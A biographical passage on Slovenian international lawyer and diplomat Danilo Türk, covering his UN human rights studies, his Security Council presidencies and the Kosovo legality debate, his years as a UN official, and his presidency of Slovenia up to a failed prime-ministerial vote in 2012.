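# Danilo Türk: international lawyer, UN official, president of Slovenia and president of Club de Madrid

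## Law professor and human rights expert, 1975–1992

Danilo Türk (born in Maribor in 1952) is a Slovenian professor of international law who has spent much of his career in or around the United Nations. He was Slovenia's first ambassador to the UN from 1992 to 2000, a UN Assistant Secretary-General from 2000 to 2005, and president of Slovenia from 2007 to 2012. In 2016 he ran for UN Secretary-General and lost. From 2020 to 2025 he presided over Club de Madrid, an association of former democratic presidents and prime ministers, and he still sits on its board. In 2022 the Secretary-General named him to a twelve-member advisory board on effective multilateralism, which means handling international problems through rules and institutions that many states share.

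### The UN and the rule of non-intervention

The UN Security Council has fifteen member states and can make decisions on peace and security that bind all UN members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a decision. The other ten members are elected for two years and have no veto. A substantive decision needs nine votes, so at least four must come from elected members. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and may bring a threat to peace before the Council, but has no army and cannot give orders to governments. An Assistant Secretary-General is a senior member of that staff, one rank below an Under-Secretary-General.

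Non-intervention is the rule of international law that a state may not coerce another state in matters that are that state's own to decide. Coercion is hard to define, and the International Court of Justice had to do so in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The Court held that the United States broke the rule by arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but it did not regard cutting off aid and imposing a trade embargo as a breach. The UN Charter places a similar limit on the UN itself, with an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. These rules leave open which matters are a state's own to decide, and whether they include a government's treatment of its own citizens.

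### From Ljubljana to Geneva

Türk earned a law degree at Ljubljana in 1975 and a master's at Belgrade in 1978, with a thesis on minority rights. He then began teaching international law at Ljubljana, where he completed his doctorate in 1982. His official biography, the Former President of the Republic of Slovenia's *Biographical note*, gives its title as "The principle of non-intervention in international relations and in international law". He became an assistant professor in December 1982 and headed the university's institute of international law from 1983 to 1992. He became a full professor in 1995, when he was already an ambassador in New York. In 1999 he returned to the subject of non-intervention in speeches to the Security Council on Kosovo. His textbook, *Foundations of International Law*, was published in 2007 and later translated into Hungarian, Czech and Russian.

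After graduating, he also became secretary, and in December 1979 chairman, of a commission on minorities and emigrants in the Socialist Alliance of Working People, a mass organisation sponsored by the ruling League of Communists. According to the Former President's biographical note, his involvement with Amnesty International also began in 1975, and he advised on many cases of human rights violations in Yugoslavia. The combination was odd, because Amnesty's Yugoslav cases were complaints against the state that the League ruled.

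His international platform was the UN Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a body of 26 experts who served in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. Governments nonetheless nominated them, and the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were states, elected them by secret ballot under regional quotas. According to the United Nations' *Election of Members of the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection* (1993), the experts' independence was not guaranteed, and as late as March 1993 the Commission was still calling on states to nominate independent people and respect their independence.

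Türk's official biography says he joined the Sub-Commission in 1984, while other accounts say 1986. The Commission held a regular election in March 1984 and the next, after a postponement, on 29 February 1988, with none in 1986. The United Nations' *Election des membres de la Sous-Commission de la lutte contre les mesures* (1987) lists him as Yugoslavia's nominee for the 1988 vote, and the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities* (1988) shows that he was the session's rapporteur by that August. He was therefore certainly a member from 1988. If he joined earlier, 1984 fits the election dates better than 1986. He may have started as an alternate, a stand-in elected together with a full member, but this is a guess.

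A member of the Sub-Commission could be appointed special rapporteur, an independent expert who studies and reports on a subject for a UN human rights body, but could not order a government to do anything. Türk received his mandate, for a study of economic, social and cultural rights, on 1 September 1988, not in 1986 as Club de Madrid states. He produced a preliminary report in 1989, which he called a set of hypotheses for his colleagues to discuss, then progress reports in 1990 and 1991 and a final report in July 1992. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Realization of economic, social and cultural rights* (1992) approved the request for the final report on 20 July, seventeen days after the date on the report.

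### Rights to food, work and housing

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights put all human rights into one text, but the UN then split them between two treaties. One protects civil and political rights such as free speech. The other covers rights to work, housing, health and education, which states are to achieve progressively. Western governments tended to rank civil and political rights higher, while socialist and most developing states tended to favor the second group.

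Türk (1989), in *Realization of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, rejected both rankings. He argued that socialist governments preferred economic rights because these called for a strong state, which many of them wanted to build anyway. Such a state could just as well become a "big spender" on armaments as a provider of welfare. People could prevent that only if they controlled the state, and for that they needed civil and political rights. The criticism was pointed, coming from Yugoslavia's nominee in June 1989. He also thought that the era of ranking rights was more or less over, but three years later Türk (1992), in *The Realization of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, observed that the former socialist states had almost entirely lost interest in economic and social rights, and that the ranking had come back with civil and political rights on top.

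Türk agreed with the jurist Philip Alston that each of these rights contains a minimum core, and that a state that fails to provide it is in violation. Without such a core, a right might entitle its holder to nothing, and so would not be a right. He was more cautious about anything beyond the core. A group of legal experts had demanded "immediate" steps from every state, but he pointed out that immediacy would vary by country and by right. He also did not want equal rights to mean equal incomes. Socialist countries had tried to reward people equally whatever they contributed, and he believed this had slowed growth until there was too little money for social services. He suggested using statistics to help identify violations, since a rise in deprivation caused by government policy could be a first sign of one.

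Much of the study concerns structural adjustment, the economic reforms that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached to their loans. More than 70 countries had been through it, and Türk complained that the programmes for economies as different as Sri Lanka, Ghana, Costa Rica and the Philippines were essentially the same. The covenant obliges each state to do what its own resources allow, which a uniform programme does not take into account. He argued that loan conditions should never infringe rights outright or threaten people's subsistence. The IMF held that nobody could realise these rights without adjustment, and its own review found better growth in African countries that had carried out the programmes in full. Türk also cited a contrary finding and did not decide between the two. He conceded that attempts to withdraw from the world economy had failed.

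Türk objected that adjustment shifted economic decisions from national governments to foreign lenders, but he also recommended that the IMF pay attention to income distribution and formally include taxes, subsidies and particular items of public spending in its programmes. He only partly addressed the tension between these positions. The IMF's traditional doctrine was to confine its conditions to broad totals. A loan condition is not obviously coercion in the Nicaragua sense, and Türk, who acknowledged that fiscal policy was an important element of sovereignty, wanted the change to come step by step. Still, a lender that examines a country's tax rates reaches further into its affairs than one that looks only at its deficit, so the recommendation is surprising from a scholar of non-intervention.

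The recommendations run to 45 paragraphs. Türk wanted the World Bank to include human rights criteria in its lending and to hear from the people a project would affect before making a decision. He wanted states to devote 5 per cent of national income to priority human needs. He also urged the UN to continue work on a protocol that would let individuals complain to the covenant's expert committee, but he doubted that new legal standards were always the answer. He noted that in most cities of the developing world, people built 60 to 90 per cent of housing themselves, without help from the state or the market. In his view, a government that could not house the poor should at least not use the law to stop them from housing themselves.

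According to Türk, his reports soon contributed to the UN's appointment of special rapporteurs on extreme poverty and on housing, and to a UN seminar on indicators. The UN did not adopt the complaints protocol until 2008, and others had advocated it before he did.

Türk presented the final report in Geneva on 20 August 1992. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 24th Meeting* (1992), he told his colleagues that one myth, that central planning would deliver economic rights automatically, was giving way to another, that markets would. The American ambassador, Morris Abram, argued that food and shelter were needs that humans shared with bears, while human rights came from the desire for expression. Once people had liberty, he said, prosperity would follow, and adding new rights would only dilute the old ones. The Norwegian expert Asbjørn Eide answered that economic rights were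 not new, since the Universal Declaration already contained them, with the support of the American who had chaired the drafting. Türk's report urged states to narrow income gaps, and a Japanese member, Ribot Hatano, asked at what point the distribution of income became just. Abram was content on one matter close to Türk's doctorate, saying that fewer countries now claimed that human rights violations on their territory were exclusively internal matters.

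### Freedom of expression

Türk wrote his other UN study with Louis Joinet, a French member of the Sub-Commission. It grew out of a working paper by Joinet in 1987 and one by Türk in 1989. *El derecho a la libertad de opinión y de expresión* (Türk and Joinet, 1992), the Spanish text of their final report, started from the covenant on civil and political rights, which makes freedom of opinion absolute but lets states limit freedom of expression. A state may do so only by law, only where necessary for a listed purpose such as national security or other people's reputations, and never so far as to destroy the principle. The covenant leaves the list of media open, which they thought important because it allowed for technical developments. It also protects information regardless of frontiers, from which they inferred that a state may not put extra restrictions on news from abroad. They were less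 enthusiastic about a "right to communicate", which a study for UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, had promoted. In their view, it remained to be seen whether anyone could turn that right into workable law, and recent political change had shown the worth of the older rights.

The study appears to have prepared the way for a more lasting UN post. In March 1993 the UN Commission on Human Rights' resolution *Right to freedom of opinion and expression* (1993) commended the report and, in the next paragraph, created a special rapporteur on freedom of expression for three years. The resolution, which passed without a vote, does not attribute the idea to the two men. Unlike them, the new rapporteur was to gather information about threats, violence and harassment against people who spoke out, especially journalists. The rapporteur reported that by 1995 detailed allegations were arriving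 in substantially larger numbers than the year before.

### Slovenia's independence

Türk initiated a Human Rights Council in Slovenia in 1987 and became its vice-president when it started work the next year. According to Club de Madrid, he prepared the draft chapter on human rights for the new constitution in 1990–1991. The chapter that parliament adopted in December 1991 includes rights to social security and health care as well as free speech, and gives the Italian and Hungarian minorities rights of their own. These provisions are close to what he had been writing in Geneva, but the similarity does not establish how much of his draft survived.

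Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991. According to the Former President's biographical note, in July and August Türk informally represented the still unrecognised state in Geneva, with the foreign minister's authorisation, in contacts with the UN, the Council of Europe and the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The note also lists him as chairman of the Sub-Commission that year. If so, Türk, whom Yugoslavia had nominated as an expert, chaired a UN body in the same year that he represented a republic leaving Yugoslavia.

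From September he belonged to the Slovene delegation at the European Community's peace conference on Yugoslavia and drafted memoranda for its arbitration body, the Badinter Commission, a panel of European judges led by Robert Badinter of France. Serbia held that the departing republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that continued to exist, while Slovenia argued that Yugoslavia was dissolving. A continuing Yugoslavia could claim the old UN seat and accuse governments that recognised Slovenia of intervening in Yugoslav affairs. If Yugoslavia dissolved, the republics would be equal successors and no Yugoslav state would remain to object.

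The biography calls Türk's memorandum of November 1991 "the key document" behind the Commission's statement that Yugoslavia had dissolved and that its successors were equal. The Commission's opinions do not support so strong a claim. In Opinion 1, of 29 November 1991, the Commission sided with Slovenia, but it found Yugoslavia "in the process of dissolution", not dissolved. It relied on public facts: republics had opted for independence, the federal bodies no longer represented all of them, and the federal authorities could not stop the fighting. It had memoranda from all six republics and the federal presidency, and singled out none. It did not declare the process complete until Opinion 8, on 4 July 1992, when it could cite events that no memorandum from November 1991 could have covered, such as the founding of a new Yugoslav state by Serbia and Montenegro. In Opinion 9, issued the same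 day, it added that no successor could claim the old state's memberships for itself alone. Türk's text may well have helped with the first finding, but only the judges could say whether it counted for more than the other submissions.

Slovenia joined the UN on 22 May 1992, without having to wait for Opinion 8. In August, Türk presented his last report in Geneva and became Slovenia's ambassador to the UN in New York.

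## Ambassador and senior official at the United Nations, 1992–2005

### Winning a seat on the Security Council

A small new member of the UN has a vote in the General Assembly and little other influence. Slovenia sought more influence by standing for election to the Security Council in 1997.

The General Assembly fills five of the Security Council's ten elected seats each year. Each region has a fixed share of the seats, the ballot is secret, and a winner needs two thirds of the votes. Members whose term is ending cannot stand again. Regional groups often agree in advance on one candidate per seat, as the African, Asian and Latin American states did in 1997. Eastern Europe, however, had two candidates for its one seat, the former Yugoslav republics of Slovenia and Macedonia. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *30th plenary meeting* (1997), Slovenia received 140 votes on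 14 October and Macedonia 30, with 114 needed.

Türk led the campaign, and The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia Celebrates 20 Years of UN Membership* credits him and his team with helping to win the seat. Macedonia's dispute with Greece over its name may also have cost it votes. The ballot was secret, so nobody can tell how much the campaign mattered.

Slovenia's seat on the Security Council brought more work than its foreign service was used to. Milan Jazbec, a Slovenian diplomat, consulted almost daily in 1998 with the foreign ministry of Sweden, another elected member. In *Slovenia in the UN Security Council 1998-1999*, Jazbec (2022) recalls that Slovenia had about 42 missions abroad and only one in Africa, in Cairo, although many of the crises before the Council were African. He calls the constant need for information a "structural shock" for a small service, and adds that some of the most important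 members use persuasion, and sometimes pressure, to get votes.

An elected member of the Security Council can vote, propose texts and hold the presidency, which rotates monthly among the members in alphabetical order. The president convenes meetings, leads consultations and speaks to the press, but can say on the Council's behalf only what the members have agreed. Slovenia held the presidency in August 1998 and November 1999.

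### August 1998

Türk furnished the Security Council president's office with Slovenian paintings and cut glass, which drew great interest from the Slovenian press. August is usually quiet, but that month the Council held nine formal meetings and 17 rounds of informal consultations and adopted five resolutions, according to *Assessment of the Work of the Security Council* (1998), a report by the Permanent Mission of Slovenia to the UN that Türk supervised.

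On 7 August 1998, bombs at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam killed more than 260 people. Six days later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1189, which condemned the attacks and called on states to help catch the perpetrators. The members had agreed the text in private beforehand. The UN Security Council's *3915th Meeting* (1998) records that the public session, including a minute's silence, lasted a quarter of an hour.

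The American response was harder to deal with. On 20 August the United States struck training camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan that it accused of producing chemical weapons, citing the right of self-defence. Sudan asked for an urgent meeting and a technical mission to establish what the factory made. Türk consulted the members one by one and reported on 28 August that they wanted to proceed gradually and needed more facts. The month ended without a mission. Slovenia held the Security Council presidency but could not force an inquiry into the conduct of a permanent member.

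The Council did better over Lockerbie, the Scottish town where a bomb brought down Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, killing 270 people. It had imposed sanctions on Libya, which would not surrender two suspects for trial in Britain or the United States. In March 1998 the Arab League proposed three alternatives: a trial in a neutral country, a trial by Scottish judges at the World Court in The Hague, or a special tribunal there (United Nations, 1998). On 24 August Britain and the United States agreed to a very similar plan. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Says He Is Pleased with United States/United Kingdom Decision on Trial* (1998), a Scottish court would sit in the Netherlands under normal Scots law, except that three judges would replace the jury.

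Three days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1192, which endorsed the plan and obliged Libya to deliver the two men. Sanctions would be suspended once the men had arrived and Libya had satisfied French judges about the bombing of another airliner. The UN Security Council's *3920th Meeting* (1998) records an ill-tempered evening meeting chaired by Türk. Libya's delegate accepted a Scottish court in the Netherlands and called this position irreversible. He complained that his government had received the legal documents only three days before, without an Arabic translation, and that the resolution contained no guarantees for the suspects. The American delegate regretted the "hostile and negative" tone and asked for straightforward acceptance.

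The suspects reached the Netherlands in April 1999, and in 2001 the court convicted one and acquitted the other. Türk may have helped the resolution pass so quickly. But the idea predated his presidency, Britain and the United States wrote the draft, and with Libya's acceptance it would probably have passed under any president.

Elected members also complained about haste. AIM's *Slovenia and Kosovo* (1998), a report by a network of journalists from the former Yugoslavia, explained that the Council often adopted texts too fast for anyone to consider these members' comments. On 28 August Türk presented a paper on the problem. He welcomed the contributions of the informal groups of interested states that did much of the drafting, but he wanted all members to be able to follow how a text was prepared and have enough time to study it. He thought the proposal was well received, and the Council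 decided to keep discussing it.

Iraq took less notice of the Council. On 5 August it partly suspended cooperation with UN weapons inspectors. The Council's members called this "totally unacceptable", but Iraq had still not resumed full cooperation by the end of the month.

Slovenia's main concern was Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority, where government forces were fighting the separatist Kosovo Liberation Army. According to RFE/RL's *Yugoslavia* (1998), Prime Minister Janez Drnovšek promised on the first day of the presidency to use it to intensify the search for a solution. On 24 August the Council issued a formal statement. Türk called it a diplomatic success that the Council alone had condemned Serb violence against civilians that month, while the European Union and NATO kept silent. A correspondent of the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* thought the statement was so general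 that the Council would have done better not to adopt it.

The correspondent was more accurate about the formal text. In informal consultations on 11 August, the members had deplored Belgrade's excessive use of force, but according to the Slovenian mission's summary, the statement expressed concern about the fighting, urged both sides to talk and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Such statements need the consent of all fifteen members, and Russia was sympathetic to Belgrade.

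### Kosovo and the use of force

The Council adopted three resolutions on Kosovo under Chapter VII in 1998, none of which authorised force. Resolution 1160 imposed an arms embargo in March. Resolution 1199, in September, demanded a ceasefire, an end to security force action against civilians, and the withdrawal of the units repressing them. Resolution 1203, in October, demanded that Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, carry out agreements it had just made with NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

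In March 1999 the Kosovo Albanians signed a peace agreement negotiated at Rambouillet in France, and Belgrade refused to. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March, and the Council met that evening at Russia's request. Slovenia was not yet a member of NATO, but its president, Milan Kučan (1999), in *The Intervention of NATO in Kosovo*, declared the same day that only force could stop the violence. Türk was therefore presenting his country's policy, though the legal construction was probably his own. He set it out in two speeches, at the UN Security Council's *3988th Meeting* (1999) on 24 March and the UN Security Council's *3989th Meeting* (1999) two days later. Put in order, the argument runs:

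1. The Council itself had found that the situation in Kosovo threatened peace and security in the region, and had acted under Chapter VII.
2. Belgrade had massively violated the resolutions, especially 1199, by attacking civilians. There were already about half a million refugees and displaced people.
3. Belgrade had refused a political settlement, so diplomacy was exhausted.
4. Some permanent members had not lived up to their special responsibility, and their "apparent absence of support" had kept the Council from authorising the necessary action.
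5. The Council had several times stayed silent when a regional organisation used force to remove a regional threat. Consistency required some reason for treating this case differently.
6. Under the Charter, the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary but not exclusive".
7. Belgrade's violence had created a "situation of necessity" and made military action inevitable, and Slovenia expected that action to stay strictly within the substance of the resolutions.

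Türk said that Slovenia would have preferred the Council to authorise the bombing "fully", a word that suggests the existing resolutions had partly authorised it. He never said outright that the bombing was lawful.

Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, relied on three articles of the Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states from using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace. Article 53 forbids regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. Lavrov did not defend Belgrade's conduct, but argued that states could fight violations of the law only "with clean hands". He also quoted the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, under which no political, military or other consideration can justify it.

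Lavrov had the stronger case on legality. Belgrade's violations gave the Council grounds for further measures, but did not transfer its powers to NATO. The Council normally permits force by authorising "all necessary means", as it did against Iraq in 1990, and in resolution 1199 it had reserved any further action for its own consideration. A lack of support from permanent members does not substitute for authorisation, because the Charter gives each of them a veto so that it can block such decisions, even if it uses that power badly. No government had put a resolution authorising the bombing to a vote.

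Türk also appealed to the Council's past silence. He named no cases, but he may have had in mind the West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone, which the Council had tolerated and later supported. Silence can perhaps pass for consent when nobody objects, but Russia and China objected loudly over Kosovo. By treating NATO as a regional organisation, Türk also brought it under Article 53 of the UN Charter, which requires the Council to authorise enforcement action by such organisations. NATO did not have that authorisation.

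The International Court of Justice had made his point about primary but not exclusive responsibility in 1962, but it was discussing the powers of the General Assembly, another UN organ, not those of a military alliance. Türk did not develop his point about "necessity", which international law recognizes as an excuse for a state that breaks a rule because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave danger. A state that pleads necessity comes close to admitting the breach, and most lawyers hold that the plea cannot excuse aggression.

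The argument works better as a reply to the draft resolution. Russia, Belarus and India wanted the Council to demand an immediate end to the bombing and describe it as a "flagrant violation" of the Charter. Türk fairly objected that their draft ignored Belgrade's breaches and did not answer NATO's stated reasons. He could also show that NATO was pursuing aims the Council had endorsed, which counts towards legitimacy, if not legality. His condition that the action stay within the substance of the Council's resolutions provided a standard for judging NATO, but the Council had little means of enforcing it because it had given no mandate.

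The draft, which demanded an end to the bombing, failed on 26 March by 3 votes to 12, with only China, Namibia and Russia in favour. It needed nine votes, so Slovenia's did not decide the outcome. Seven of the twelve opponents were outside NATO, which made the vote a serious diplomatic defeat for Russia. But rejecting the draft did not authorise the bombing, and its opponents did not all share Türk's view of the law. Malaysia opposed the draft but insisted in the same speech that the Council should approve any use of force. Britain called the intervention an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, while the Netherlands based it on resolution 1203.

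Later assessments tended to judge the campaign's legality separately from its morality. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham, concluded in 2000 that the campaign was illegal but legitimate. The same year, the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons found it legally dubious but morally justified.

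The International Court of Justice never decided the matter. In 2004 it dismissed Yugoslavia's remaining cases against NATO members because Yugoslavia had not been a UN member when it brought them in 1999. Yugoslavia had claimed the old federation's seat in the 1990s and joined as a new member only in 2000.

Türk's position fits part of his work on non-intervention. China told the Security Council that Kosovo was Yugoslavia's own affair. Türk could answer, consistent with what he had argued about human rights in Geneva, that a government's violence against its own citizens had stopped being a purely internal matter, at the latest when the Council invoked Chapter VII. But the ban on force is a separate rule, and it still applies when a government abuses its people. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice had held that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for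 human rights. Türk's two speeches do not address that judgment, which is odd given the subject of his doctorate.

### November 1999 and the prevention of conflict

The bombing ended in June 1999, and the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration. When Türk took the chair again in November, the mission's head, Bernard Kouchner, reported that most refugees had returned and 95 per cent of children were back at school. Kouchner also said it was hard to encourage Serbs to come home because nobody could yet fully guarantee their safety. Attacks on non-Albanians were still frequent in late November.

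The Permanent Representative of Slovenia's *Assessment of the Work of the Security Council* (1999) lists seven resolutions for the month. The most consequential created MONUC, a mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that later became one of the UN's largest peacekeeping operations. The Congo war had broken out during Türk's first presidency, which ended with a call for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops. By his second, there was a ceasefire agreement for the Council to support. Members still disagreed about authorising 500 military observers in advance, but after lengthy negotiations they voted unanimously for the mission on 30 November.

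On 9 November, Türk introduced a draft statement on Somalia on behalf of Slovenia, rather than as Council president. It supported a peace initiative by Djibouti. Experts from the member states negotiated the text, and the Council adopted it three days later. In other business he was mainly a spokesman. On 15 November, for example, he announced that sanctions the Council had decided on in October had taken effect against the Taliban because they had not handed over Osama bin Laden.

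The Council's president has more freedom to choose a subject for public debate, and Slovenia chose the prevention of armed conflict. Thirty-eight speakers took part over two days. Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed that the Council send more fact-finding missions, set up a working group on early warning and hold regular meetings on prevention. Some members emphasised state sovereignty, while others emphasised the duty to prevent humanitarian catastrophes. Several speakers accused the Council of double standards and wanted it to show the same resolve in Africa as elsewhere.

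The Council's closing statement affirmed the sovereign equality and territorial integrity of all states. Many governments probably wanted that assurance after Kosovo, but the statement did not settle when prevention may override a government's wishes. By the time Annan issued a full report on prevention in June 2001, Türk was working for him.

### Assistant Secretary-General, 2000–2005

Slovenia's term on the Security Council ended in December 1999, and in February 2000 Türk became UN Assistant Secretary-General for Political Affairs. As a UN official, he no longer represented Slovenia and could not take instructions from any government. An Under-Secretary-General headed his department, which followed conflicts, briefed the Council and prepared advice and reports for Secretary-General Kofi Annan.

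For example, in November 1999, Türk's last month as Council president, an official from the office of the Assistant Secretary-General briefed the Council on Bougainville, an island of Papua New Guinea where the UN was helping the parties to negotiate after a civil war. The official explained that the parties would not settle the island's political future by the end of the year. Annan wanted to keep the UN's small political office there for another twelve months, and the Council members supported this. Türk, as president, then wrote to Annan that they had taken note of his intention. The official provided knowledge and an argument, but Annan and the Council made the decision, and a settlement depended on the parties.

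The Former President of the Republic of Slovenia's biographical note describes Türk's duties as "analytical and advisory" and names about a dozen crises, including Afghanistan, Iraq, North Korea, Myanmar and Haiti. The list indicates the range of his work but is not evidence that he changed the course of any of these crises. InterAction Council's *Danilo Türk* adds that he worked on preventive diplomacy and on the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must protect their people from mass atrocities and that others should act through the UN if they fail. UN members endorsed the principle in September 2005, after he had left, and a biography cannot establish how much he contributed to that.

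His views on prevention are better documented. In March 2002 he discussed the place of human rights in peace work in the Carnegie Council's *Interview with Danilo Türk*. He also knew the subject from serving in the later 1990s on the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights.

Türk said that human rights had value in themselves and that their connection with preventing wars was indirect. Discrimination against a minority, for example, could be an early sign of conflict. He did not want new human rights standards created for the purpose of prevention. Existing human rights reports were often of limited use to political decision-makers because they described violations without enough social and political background. He thought poor reporting might have contributed to the failure to prevent the fighting in Macedonia in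 2001, a frank remark from an official whose responsibilities included the Balkans. He wanted reports to include policy recommendations and an assessment of where a situation was heading, while accepting that others might assess it differently.

Human rights reports went to the Commission on Human Rights and the General Assembly, but the Security Council had been reluctant to receive them formally. Türk saw a change in resolution 1366 of 2001, which invited the Secretary-General to inform the Council of potential conflicts arising from human rights violations, among other causes. His example of a good warning was the report of the special rapporteur on Rwanda before the 1994 genocide. Governments had not acted on that report even though it was clear and timely, so better reports alone would not have overcome their unwillingness to act.

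He was more practical about what happens after a war. An independent judiciary or a credible press needs technical skill and money as well as an understanding of rights, and in his experience the UN often understood rights but lacked the skill and money. Governments welcomed advice but resented monitoring, so it was hard to combine the two in one mission. He left open whether to prosecute past atrocities at once or wait until national institutions could take the lead.

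Asked how prevention could avoid looking like intervention, Türk described it as a form of "cooperation" under the Charter. He said a responsible state would prevent armed conflict and accept help when it needed it. He recommended "proactive engagement" by the UN, with due regard for sovereignty and for the needs that governments themselves defined. This position is much closer to the traditional rule of non-intervention than his speeches of March 1999, but he may not have changed his mind. In 1999 he was defending force after negotiations had failed, while in 2002 he was describing work that a government could refuse to allow. He did not explain in the interview what the UN should do if a government refused.

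Türk left the Secretariat in 2005 and returned to Ljubljana that summer, after thirteen years in New York, to teach international law again.

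## President of Slovenia and candidate for UN Secretary-General, 2007–2016

### The 2007 election

Türk had been back in Ljubljana for two years when he ran for president of Slovenia. He belonged to no party, but the Social Democrats, the liberal party Zares and the pensioners' party DeSUS supported him against Lojze Peterle, the centre-right candidate. According to the National Electoral Commission's *Elections of the president 2007* (2007), Peterle took 28.73 per cent in the first round on 21 October, Türk 24.47 per cent and Mitja Gaspari, a former governor of the central bank, 24.09 per cent. Türk beat Gaspari to a place in the run-off by only 3,717 votes.

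In the run-off on 11 November, Türk beat Peterle by 68.03 per cent to 31.97. According to the National Electoral Commission, he led in all eight constituencies, with his best result, 73 per cent, in his native Maribor. His vote rose from 241,349 to 677,333. Even if every Gaspari voter had switched to him, he would have needed nearly 200,000 more votes to reach that total, so he probably also won over most supporters of the nationalist Zmago Jelinčič, who had come fourth with 19 per cent. Türk took office on 22 December 2007.

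A Slovenian president has few powers. The government makes domestic and foreign policy and answers to the 90-member National Assembly, whose laws the president cannot veto. The president is commander-in-chief of the armed forces, calls parliamentary elections, appoints ambassadors the government proposes, and grants pardons and decorations. The president also proposes Constitutional Court judges, whom the Assembly elects, and after a parliamentary election nominates a prime minister, who needs 46 votes in the Assembly.

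Türk encountered the limits of his office almost immediately. Slovenia held the presidency of the European Union in the first half of 2008, and the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Opposition candidate Danilo Türk wins the presidential election in Slovenia* predicted that his diplomatic experience would be an advantage. But the government ran the EU presidency, and the prime minister, Janez Janša of the right-wing Slovenian Democratic Party (SDS), chaired the meetings of EU leaders.

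In Baltic Worlds' *Election 2012 Presidential Elections in Slovenia* (2013), the Ljubljana political scientist Tomaž Deželan called the president's duties "more or less ceremonial" but thought the office mattered more than its powers suggest. It is the only national executive post that voters fill directly. Earlier presidents had also kept some moral authority by staying out of corruption scandals and, to some extent, party quarrels.

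Some of Türk's initiatives depended on his standing rather than on formal powers. The biographical note of the Former President of the Republic of Slovenia lists a project on UN Security Council reform in 2008, aid for disabled children in Gaza in 2009, and a foundation for child victims of violence in 2010. Security Council reform was the hardest for him to achieve, because changing the Council's membership requires an amendment to the UN Charter. Two thirds of UN members must ratify the amendment, including all five permanent members of the Council. The Council's size has not changed since Slovenia sat on it.

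### The Croatian border and the communist past

Slovenia and Croatia had disagreed about their border since independence, above all about the Bay of Piran and Slovenia's access to the open sea. From late 2008 Slovenia used its EU membership to hold up Croatia's accession talks. In November 2009 prime ministers Borut Pahor of Slovenia and Jadranka Kosor of Croatia agreed to let an international tribunal set the border, and Slovenia lifted its blockade.

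Türk supported the agreement. Janša's party, by then in opposition, opposed it. The main objection, a serious one, was that Slovenia was giving up its best leverage before it knew what the tribunal would decide. The case for arbitration was that this leverage would have ended anyway once Croatia joined the EU, and that years of negotiation had produced nothing both parliaments would accept. Slovenian voters approved the agreement in June 2010 with 51.5 per cent. Croatia pulled out in 2015, after leaked recordings showed that the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed was secretly discussing the case with a Slovenian official. The tribunal continued and in 2017 gave Slovenia most of the bay, but Croatia does not recognise the award.

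Two disputes in 2009 further damaged Türk's standing with the right. In March investigators opened a sealed mine at Huda Jama and found the remains of hundreds of people whom the communist authorities had killed without trial after the Second World War. When journalists asked Türk about it at an event for International Women's Day, he declined to discuss what he called a "second-rate" topic. His critics took this as contempt for the victims and as proof that a president from the left would not face the crimes of the wartime Partisans. Türk said he had meant the political exploitation of the find, not the killings, which he condemned. His explanation is plausible, but he had chosen his words badly, which matters for a president whose influence lies mainly in what he says in public.

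Later that year Türk decorated Tomaž Ertl, Slovenia's interior minister under communism, for Operation North, in which the Slovenian police stopped supporters of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević from holding a mass rally in Ljubljana in December 1989. Similar rallies had helped to bring down the leaderships of Vojvodina and Montenegro, so there was a good case that the police had protected Slovenia's path to democracy and independence. But Ertl had also been minister in 1988, when the ministry's secret police arrested Janša, then a dissident journalist. A military court later convicted Janša of betraying a military secret. Türk maintained that he was honouring the operation, not Ertl's whole career. The distinction was fair in principle, but the state had still decorated Ertl himself, and Janša's supporters were unlikely to approve.

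### Choosing a prime minister, 2011–2012

Pahor's centre-left government lost a series of referendums in 2011 and then, in September, a vote of confidence. No candidate to replace him had majority support, so Türk dissolved the National Assembly and called an election for 4 December, the first early election in Slovenia's history. The Slovenia Times reported that Positive Slovenia, a new centre-left party led by the mayor of Ljubljana, Zoran Janković, came first with 28.5 per cent of the vote and 28 seats. Janša's SDS came second.

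Türk nominated Janković for prime minister. On the eve of the vote he said the election result reflected a wish for change, and he expressed disappointment that the Virant List, a small centre-right party, had turned Janković down. Janković got 42 votes on 11 January 2012, four short of the number he needed, according to *Janković Loses Vote for PM-Elect*, a report by the Slovenian press agency STA. It was the first time since independence that the Assembly had rejected a president's nominee in the first round.

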